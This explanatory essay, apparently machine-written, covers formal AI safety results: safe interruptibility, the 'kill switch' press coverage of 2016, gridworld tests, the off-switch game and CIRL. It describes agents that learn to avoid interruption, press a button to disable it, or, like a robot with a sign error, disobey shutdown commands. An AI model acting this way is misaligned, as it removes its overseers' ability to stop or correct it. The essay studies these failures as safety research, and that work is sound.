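# What formal AI safety theorems prove and what their abstracts claim

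## How to read a theorem about AI safety

Researchers in formal AI safety describe an artificial agent and its surroundings mathematically, state a property they care about, such as that the agent lets people shut it down, and prove that the property holds or that it cannot. Their work draws on decision theory, the theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the older practice of proving computer programs correct. Most readers learn about the results from titles, abstracts, press releases and news stories, which are shorter than the theorems and usually leave out some of their conditions.

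A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion follows". A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. In AI safety, the assumptions mostly describe a simplified mathematical model of the agent and its world. Checking the proof cannot show whether a real machine resembles that model.

A great deal can sit in the "if". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of shutting down, so that a system able to break out of its container would use that ability to press its own off button. The paper sketches an "informal theorem" that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, and it rests on four assumptions:

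- some level of capability below the dangerous one is enough to break out of the inner container;
- developers will test an AI at such an intermediate level before they try stronger ones;
- that AI will in fact break out at once and press the button;
- people will then immediately stop building stronger AI.

The third assumption is the behaviour the proposal is meant to produce, and the fourth is a prediction about human restraint. The paper calls the assumptions rather strong but argues that spelling them out is instructive. That seems right, because a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which assumption to question.

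### A robot that can work or shut down

Many of these theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A very small MDP might describe a robot with two states, On and Off. When the robot is On, it can work, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it On, or shut down, which earns a single bonus b and moves it to Off. It then stays Off and earns no further reward.

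A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. Policies are compared by adding up their rewards over time, usually with each later step's reward scaled down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The robot that works for ever collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the robot that shuts down at once collects b. Working for a while and then shutting down gives a total between those two, so it never exceeds the larger of them. The optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward, is therefore to work for ever if b is smaller than 1/(1 − γ) and to shut down at once if b is larger.

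Suppose the bonus is 3. With γ = 0.9, working forever is worth 10, so the optimal robot never shuts down. With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, working forever is worth 2, so the optimal robot shuts down immediately.

Quantifiers matter as much as assumptions. "There exists a bonus for which the optimal robot keeps working" is true but nearly useless, since one example proves it. "For all bonuses the optimal robot keeps working" is false, since a bonus of 11 is a counterexample at γ = 0.9. "For most bonuses the optimal robot keeps working" is neither true nor false until somebody decides how to count bonuses. If b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the robot keeps working in half the cases, but if the range extends to 100, it does so in only a tenth.

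Safety claims are usually "for all" claims, which makes them hard to support by testing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines a program as safe if no input, run for any number of steps, produces a violation, so one working exploit refutes the claim, and passed tests cannot establish it unless they cover every case. A proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one, typically by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. For example, if a robot arm starts at rest and every control step keeps its speed under the limit, its speed stays under the limit in every run.

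A safety proof of this kind covers every run of the model. Kang and Kim list four further conditions for it to cover the deployed system: the proof checker must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the system as built. The proof itself establishes none of these. Pure mathematics has counterparts to the first three conditions but not the fourth, because its theorems don't describe a deployed system.

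### Four terms

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. The two-state robot model is too simple to represent corrigibility because it has no operator. Theorems about corrigibility need a model in which the human can act.

An impact measure penalizes an agent for how much its actions change what is possible in its surroundings. The designer subtracts this penalty from the reward, hoping the agent will do its task without breaking things.

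A specification is a precise statement of the property a system must have, such as "the arm never moves faster than one metre per second." "The arm is safe" is too vague to be a specification until "safe" is defined.

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes formal methods as a way to "mathematically prove the correctness of an AI model's behaviour". Correctness here can only mean agreement with the specification someone wrote.

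### Where a claim widens

An informal claim, the version of a theorem put into words in a title, abstract or news story, can be broader than the theorem without anyone lying. This often happens because a proof needs an exact definition, the author borrows an everyday word for it, and readers assume the everyday meaning. The much-cited "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is reputed to prove that any agent able to control a system is in some sense a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, one that involves no chance. The word "model" refers to that policy, even if the policy is to do the same thing in every state.

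People also drop a theorem's assumptions when they restate it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with all four of its axioms. The agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and mixing both gambles with the same third one does not change which it prefers. An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Without the axioms, this becomes "rational agents maximise utility", which is easily extended to the claim that any agent that does otherwise can be exploited. *There are no coherence theorems* (EJT) argues that AI safety writers have for about fifteen years appealed to theorems supporting this last claim, and that no such theorems exist. Levine does give an exploitation argument, in which an agent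 with circular preferences pays to trade its way round the circle and ends up poorer, but it supports only one of the four axioms.

A trained agent can also differ from an ideal one. An optimal policy is whatever maximises the sum, however hard it is to find. Levine notes that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, enough to update beliefs exactly and search through exponentially many futures. He adds that agents trained on a reward often do not pursue that reward once deployed. A trained robot that had never tried the shutdown action would not have learned about the bonus, and might keep working even if the bonus were 1,000.

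Asymptotic results, which describe the limit of unlimited time or data, can be misread in a similar way. They guarantee nothing about any finite time. For example, a robot that ignores the first billion presses of its off switch and obeys every later one satisfies the statement "in the limit, the robot obeys".

A bound can also be true and rule out nothing, like a guarantee that the probability of failure is at most 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and a theorem about optimality can be vacuous too. AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions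 of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because wherever two policies choose differently, the class contains an environment that rewards the first policy's choice and punishes the second's. The original theorem is still correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that repeats one action forever. The earlier paper's claim was fairly cautious, since it called Pareto optimality only a necessary condition for an optimal agent. It also pointed to a more demanding "balanced" version, which Leike and Hutter showed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer.

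Headlines go further and drop the model or the exact statement. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement listed as Erdős Problem 124, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof. Mindplex reported this under the headline *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. The article itself quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis in one statement of the problem, which made that version a consequence of a known result. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Lean had confirmed that the proof was valid, but not that the formal statement matched the intended problem.

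### Five questions

Five questions help trace a claim back to its theorem, and they apply to each of the nine cases that follow: what the paper proves, under which assumptions, what its abstract claims, what other people said about the result, and who, if anyone, corrected it. The paper by Richens and colleagues is a good test case because its title states no conditions.

What they proved is that an observer can work out how an agent's world behaves from the agent's policy alone. The method is to set the agent either-or goals. Asked to bring it about either that an action leads to a certain state at most k times in n tries, or that it does so more than k times, a competent agent goes for the likelier option, and the value of k at which its choice switches gives away the underlying probability P. The error in the estimate is at most

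√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is now the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its highest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Take P = 0.5 and an agent that never falls short of the best. At n = 2 the permitted error is 0.71, which is vacuous, because no guess at a probability of 0.5 can miss by more than 0.5. At n = 51 it is 0.10. An agent with δ = 0.9 has to manage sequences of 501 sub-goals before the bound is that tight.

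The assumptions are that the world is finite and has fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state and acts without randomness, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes the robot described above, because the robot cannot leave Off. It also excludes any world with a permanent shutdown or an irreversible accident, which is a large gap for safety work.

The abstract refers to "any agent capable of generalizing to multi-step goal-directed tasks". "Multi-step" is accurate, because a second theorem in the paper shows that the policy of an agent concerned only with the next step may reveal nothing. "Any agent" is fair in that training and architecture make no difference, but the abstract omits the restrictions on the world, which the body of the paper states openly. The body also says the theorem shows that a model can be recovered from the policy, not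 that the agent plans with it. That caution matters because *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", with uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an approximate table of transition probabilities.

Later writers described the result with some care. Levine's summary gives the technical sense of "contain" but omits the condition that every state be reachable. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes the original as holding "within a particular framework" and names two of its assumptions in the abstract. The theorem needed no correction, and Cifuentes extended it to agents that randomise their actions and to worlds that agents can only partly observe. For randomising agents, the extended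 result requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. It still assumes a finite world in which every state remains reachable.

### What a theorem about a simplified world is worth

A theorem about a simplified world can be evidence about the real one, even though nearly every assumption in this literature is false of real systems. The strength of that evidence depends on how the conclusion changes as the assumptions start to fail. For example, with a bonus of 3, the two-state robot's optimal policy changes at γ = 2/3. An analyst who assumes γ is 0.90 when it is really 0.88 still gets the right answer about shutdown, but one who assumes 0.67 when it is really 0.66 gets the wrong answer, even though the error is smaller.

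Sceptics reply that in complicated environments it is very hard to find assumptions that are both true and simple enough to write down. An engineer may prove that a bridge holds under any load below some limit, yet the bridge may collapse because wind makes it resonate, an effect the load model left out. Defenders of theory usually answer that the equations of motion predict such resonance even if nobody thought to ask about it, and that without theory we can't tell which test results carry over to untested conditions. Both the objection and the defence seem sound. Theory is more useful where trial and error is expensive, and least useful where the model leaves out the cause of the failure.

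Sometimes an experiment can show how far a result holds outside its assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate did not hold and its bound did not apply. A simplified version of the recovery method still reconstructed the world with a low average error, which shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem. This is decent evidence that the result can hold even for agents that fail completely at some goals. The experiment provides no evidence about irreversible worlds, because every state in the test world could be reached from every other, as the theorem assumes.

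## Safely interruptible agents and the "kill switch" headlines of 2016

In June 2016 several news outlets reported that Google was building a kill switch for artificial intelligence. The source was a conference paper by Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how people can interrupt an agent while it is learning without teaching it to avoid interruption.

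"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in and never meant the rescues to be part of the task. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because it is likely to introduce another bias.

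### Interruption as an override

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, where one might have expected an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, an "interruption policy", such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, chooses the actions in place of the agent's own policy π. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the agent had decided on those actions itself. The probability of an action a becomes

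θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a),

where π_INT is the interruption policy, I is 1 if the button is down and 0 if it is not, and θ is the probability that the override then takes hold. So θ measures how often the button works, not how often people press it. Both θ and I are part of the agent's design.

A policy π is safely interruptible if, were interruptions to stop at time t, the agent's expected reward from following π undisturbed from then on would approach the best achievable as t grows without limit. This has to hold for every interruption policy and every rule for triggering it, under some schedule on which θ rises towards 1. The strong version requires the shortfall in expected reward to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does, so an agent that blunders at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever can still meet the weak version.

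The definition is about reward, and it makes the agent indifferent to the button. The agent has no reason to go out of its way to disable the button, but it also has no reason to protect it, so it will cut the button's cable if the cable blocks the best route to its goal.

### Why Q-learning ignores the interruptions

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including interruptions, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. A two-state example from the paper, with a discount factor of 0.5, illustrates the difference. In state 1, the agent can take action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it there, or action a, which earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 again, but the operator sometimes forces b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is best and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5)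 = 2, compared with 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 for staying in state 1 with b.

Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

reward + γ × (highest estimate for any action in the new state).

Suppose the estimates have settled at their uninterrupted values. The agent takes action a in state 1, and the operator then forces action b in state 2.

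1. The move to state 2 earned 1, and the highest estimate there is 2, for action a. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate for a in state 1 stays at 2, whatever the operator does next.
2. The forced b earns 0, so its target is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent learns, correctly, that b is a poor action in state 2.
3. That low estimate never reaches state 1, because Q-learning passes back only the highest one. In state 1 the agent still prefers a, at 2, to b, at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9.

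Sarsa, a similar on-policy algorithm, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. When the operator forces b, the target for a in state 1 drops to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If this happens half the time, the average is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying put. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid state 2, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is not safely interruptible. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, calculates the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, so the interruptions no longer affect the target.

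### What the proofs need

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa concern MDPs, and they hold under these conditions:

- the world is finite, rewards are bounded, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the learning steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own random exploration fades to nothing;
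- θ rises to 1 in the limit.

The last two conditions are in tension. If someone always pulls the robot back from the cliff edge, it never learns where its own choices there would lead, so the button has to fail sometimes. One schedule the paper proves sufficient is θ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the button still fails on about 7% of presses after a million steps, and the failure rate takes roughly 10⁴³ steps to fall to 1%. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start, but the agent then explores less in exactly the situations where people interrupt it, and the theorem does not quantify how much this delays learning. A different schedule, which counts visits to each state, reaches a 1% failure rate after 10,000 visits to a state. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

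As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the reachability condition rules out a switch that kills the agent for good.

Orseau and Armstrong then consider much larger classes of environment. AIXI is a poor candidate because, without extra exploration, it need not approach optimal behaviour even on average. They instead use another uncomputable agent, which works through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one consistent with its experience, and occasionally explores at random. The original version explores so rarely that the button would have to fail on 38% of presses after a million steps. With more frequent exploration, the required failure rate falls to about 7%, and the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. These environments can contain irreversible mistakes, but past mistakes do not count against the agent because the definition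 compares it with the best policy from its current situation.

The paper proves that interruptions do not bias what certain agents learn in the long run. It assumes that the override works with probability θ and that nothing the agent does can change that. It also makes the strong assumption that the operator "has designed a correct reward function", although newspapers would soon describe the agent as rogue.

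### The abstract

Most of the abstract is accurate. Its opening two sentences, on imperfect agents and the occasional need to "press the big red button", are motivation. The next warns that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button". The two-state example and the Sarsa theorem support the part about avoidance, but the model contains no button that an agent could disable. (The off-switch game, another model from 2016, does give the robot that choice.)

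The abstract then states the aim, which is to "make sure" that an agent will not learn to prevent or seek interruption. That is strong wording for a result about behavior as time goes to infinity, although "explores a way" softens it. The sentence on Q-learning and Sarsa correctly claims only that "some agents" are safely interruptible or can easily be made so, but it omits the assumptions of a finite environment and endless exploration. The closing sentence, on ideal agents, keeps the condition "deterministic" and omits only the word "weakly".

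The paper's introduction goes further than its abstract. It presents the ideal agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown, and concludes that the agent "will not try to prevent a human operator" from interrupting it. Within the paper's model, this refutes the claim that every such agent must resist, but it provides little reassurance about an agent that can access its own override.

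### Who wrote "kill switch"

The authors themselves used the phrase "big red button". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, posted the abstract on 1 June 2016 and described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Two days later, Business Insider India used the phrase in the headline *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016). The article did not mention a kill switch, and it included the authors' caveat that it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible.

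The phrase "kill switch" came from the press. The hardware company DFRobot used it in the title of *Google is Working on a Kill Switch to Prevent an AI Uprising* (2016), posted on 6 June. TechRadar also used it in the headline of *Don't panic*, which credits the technology site Engadget. Engadget is therefore the most likely origin, though someone else may have used the phrase earlier.

Neither phrase appears in Oxford's announcement of 8 June, Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). A longer version from the Future of Humanity Institute mentions an emergency "off" mechanism, and its best example fits the theorem well. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth switch it off and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds. They don't want it to learn about these rescues, because nobody will perform them on Mars. Both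 versions say the ideal agent can succeed in "any computable environment", omitting the abstract's restriction to deterministic ones.

The articles under the headlines vary in accuracy. TechRadar promised a way to turn off "super intelligent systems no matter how big their egos get", but also reported that the aim was to keep machines from wanting to disable the button, and that scheduled interruptions might be harder. Motherboard gave the best explanation of the override, including that the agent seems to decide on the interruption policy itself. It then concluded that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The paper assumes that the agent can be interrupted rather than proving it, and even that assumption is weaker than Motherboard's claim, since the proofs rely on a button that sometimes fails.

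eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) retold the warehouse example correctly. But it began with "what amounts to a kill switch" against systems like HAL 9000, and later described the paper as a design for an AI that recognises its own flaws and helps people to fix them. MIRI had used nearly those words to define corrigibility in general, and eWeek applied them to the one piece that the paper formalises. At the World Economic Forum, Myers, in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, kept some distance from the phrase in the text ("as it's been termed") and quoted the abstract's statement of its aim. A reader who saw only the headline got none of that.

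In 2017, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called the press description misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the difficulty lies in training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also found a limit to the original result. For example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, except when Bob's car is so close that braking would cause a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes afraid to brake, even though his override still works. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent does not prevent this, because each car also learns from the other's interruptions. They prove that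 the problem can be solved if the agents can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

### The gridworld test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Orseau co-wrote, includes a small test of the same idea. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. The direct route passes through a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button.

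According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts it, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. When interrupted episodes are counted as −100, the direct route averages −29, so an agent that only maximises reward takes the detour and presses the button. The safety score, which the agent never sees, ignores interrupted episodes and so favours the direct route.

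Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, went straight to the goal, as the theory predicts. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* says that Rainbow "correctly goes directly to the goal". The paper adds that this required a small change to the code. When the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow had to learn from "up", the action actually taken. The team also switched off multi-step returns, a standard feature of Rainbow that would have made it partly on-policy. The test only illustrates the theorem, because it used one algorithm of each kind and the two differ in other respects. It also shows how much the result depends on these implementation details.

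Another gridworld shows a drawback of off-policy learning. It contains a flask of whisky that makes the agent's later moves more random. Rainbow, which learns off-policy, drinks the whisky because it values the route as though its later moves would be unaffected. A Sarsa version of Rainbow learns to avoid the flask. Off-policy learning ignores the difference between the ideal policy and what the agent actually does, which helps when a human operator causes that difference but hurts when the agent's own randomness does.

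### Language-model agents

The 2016 theorems do not cover today's language-model agents. Developers mostly train these with policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues list as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods can easily be repaired. The theorems also assume that an agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, which no language model does. And a model may pick up ideas about shutdown from its training text before anyone interrupts it, so the experiments on shutdown resistance in language models concern a partly different problem. The warning about credit still applies. If people stop an agent halfway through a task and training scores the run as a failure, the agent can learn to avoid whatever made them stop it.

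In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on a text version of the gridworld without explaining the rewards or the safety goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a safety score of 41, about the maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored −18. Qwen's reasoning, however, showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When it walked onto the tile and the interruption stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The paper's reinforcement-learning runs used other gridworlds, so they do not show whether a language model trained on this one would learn to press the button.

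## The off-switch game and the promise of deference

Orseau and Armstrong assumed an override that the agent cannot disable. In *The Off-Switch Game*, published the same year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2016) studied a robot that can disable its off switch. They found that the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the human wants and expects the human to use the switch sensibly. Stuart Russell, a co-author, later presented the game in talks under the words "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial".

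### Why an uncertain robot waits

The game has one robot, one human and one round. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead (U) or switches it off (0).

The human knows U. The robot has only a prior, a set of starting probabilities for the values U might take. Its only goal is to get the human as much value as it can.

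A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. A robot that is 95% sure of +10 gets 9 from acting and 9.5 from waiting, so greater confidence shrinks the incentive to wait but doesn't remove it. The argument requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 in the first example and the robot would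 do better to act.

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the same four researchers introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In a CIRL game, the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, gives an example in which a human values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, and the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, they are worth $1.02, the most possible at that step, but the robot then makes 90 more staples, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the items are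 worth two cents less, but the robot learns that the values are nearly equal and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which falls below the 2 from acting once e exceeds 0.4. The threshold depends on what the robot believes:

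| Robot's belief about U | Acting | Waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −10 (40%) | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| +10 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | 0.34 |
| +10 (certain) | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A possible disaster makes it more willing to defer, as in the third row. The last row, a corollary in the original paper, covers a robot that is certain of U. Such a robot will defer only to a human who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

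A person who errs one time in ten would keep control of the robot in the first row and lose control of the one in the second. The first robot could become the second just by learning about its user, which can't happen in a game with one round. Critics call this the problem of "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI whose goal is whatever is written in an envelope. It stops making paperclips when someone tells it that the envelope contains a different goal. Once it is sure what is written there, however, it has nothing to learn from being told to stop.

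Deference also requires that asking reduce the robot's payoff very little. The robot in the second row gains only 0.5 by waiting for a perfect human, so it will not wait if the delay loses more than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with human error in the second half of their paper. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. Their formal model is a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. With β = 5, this human allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

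σ² × (the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions track U closely. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the normal distribution and this error curve are often unrealistic, and they did without both. In their version, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the human's error rates e₁ for good actions and e₂ for bad ones. Waiting beats acting when

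(1 − p) × L × (1 − e₂) > p × G × e₁,

that is, when the harm that the human rightly prevents outweighs the benefit that the human wrongly prevents. (In one term, the theorem as printed has the human's success rate where the error rate belongs, but the last line of the proof is right.) This correction makes the original result more general and leaves its conclusion standing.

### The abstract

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim little in their abstract. They "analyze a simple game" and conclude that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives leads to safer designs. The word "appropriate" is justified, because they also found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

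The abstract is less clear about how rational the human must be. It mentions a perfectly rational human only in connection with traditional robots, which take their objective as given. Uncertain robots also need a fairly competent human, but the authors first state this condition plainly in the introduction ("provided **H** is not too irrational"). They also write in the abstract that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off "in this setting", but this is not true for every human they later consider. If we reverse the odds in the first example, so that the action is probably bad, waiting is worth 4 − 10e, and the robot does better to switch itself off once e exceeds 0.4. One of the paper's graphs covers this kind of case.

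"The Off-Switch Game" leaves repeated interaction and errors in the robot's model to future work. Its conclusion also points out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

### "Provably beneficial"

Russell's early wording was close to the theorem. In workshop slides, Russell (2017) wrote of shutdown, "Theorem: it's in the robot's interest to allow it". In conference slides from the same month, Russell (2017) used "provably beneficial" to describe a goal, calling for AI research to move "towards provably beneficial systems".

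Two years later, Russell was also using "provably beneficial" to describe a result. His 2019 slides show a diagram of the off-switch game with two theorems. The first is that the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off, and the second is "robot is provably beneficial". His slides for another talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, include only the second theorem.

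The game does support a narrow version of that claim. A robot that chooses the best of the three options can expect to leave the human no worse off than if it had been switched off, since switching off is one of the options. But the robot calculates this expectation from its own beliefs, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those beliefs. The further claim that an uncertain robot always defers holds only if the human makes no mistakes, the robot's prior allows for the action being bad, the game has a single round in which asking carries no penalty, and the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't.

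In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the much broader claim that uncertainty about objectives is crucial to building "AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans". He states the off-switch result without the condition that the human is rational, and adds that the robot will in general "defer to human control actions". He does mention assumptions about the robot's prior for a related result about CIRL.

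Russell acknowledged the gaps. Both sets of slides with the "provably beneficial" theorem list irrational humans as a topic for further work, and the essay treats the theory as unfinished. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell conceded that researchers were a long way from proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world. An audience looking at a slide headed "theorem" could easily miss these caveats.

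### A sign error

If the human is perfectly rational and the robot knows it, the robot will wait whatever the exact probabilities in its prior. Those probabilities matter once the human makes mistakes. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot that is 95% sure of +10 acts without asking. If the true probability of +10 is only 30%, acting loses 4 on average, while waiting would have gained 2.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, presents a more extreme case. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The robot then calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human says. As a result, the human gets −50 in 5% of all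 cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average under any strategy.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot is certain that the risky action is better and thinks that the human occasionally errs. Like the robot in the last row of the table, it has no reason to obey. Carey found that hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown commands helps. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys, and this strategy is worth 0.9. But the losses return if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommended a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

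*Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and three of the original authors, had already argued that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. To guard against bad models, the paper proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks how well it predicts the human's orders. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey replied with the example of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. It scores its predictions as perfect and, after the trial, always performs the wrong one of the two, so if the right one is shutting down, it never shuts down again.

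*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether such conditional obedience is a feature or a bug. It is useful when the robot's model is good, but people need an off switch mainly for when the model is bad, which favours Carey's separate module. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

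### What only the robot knows

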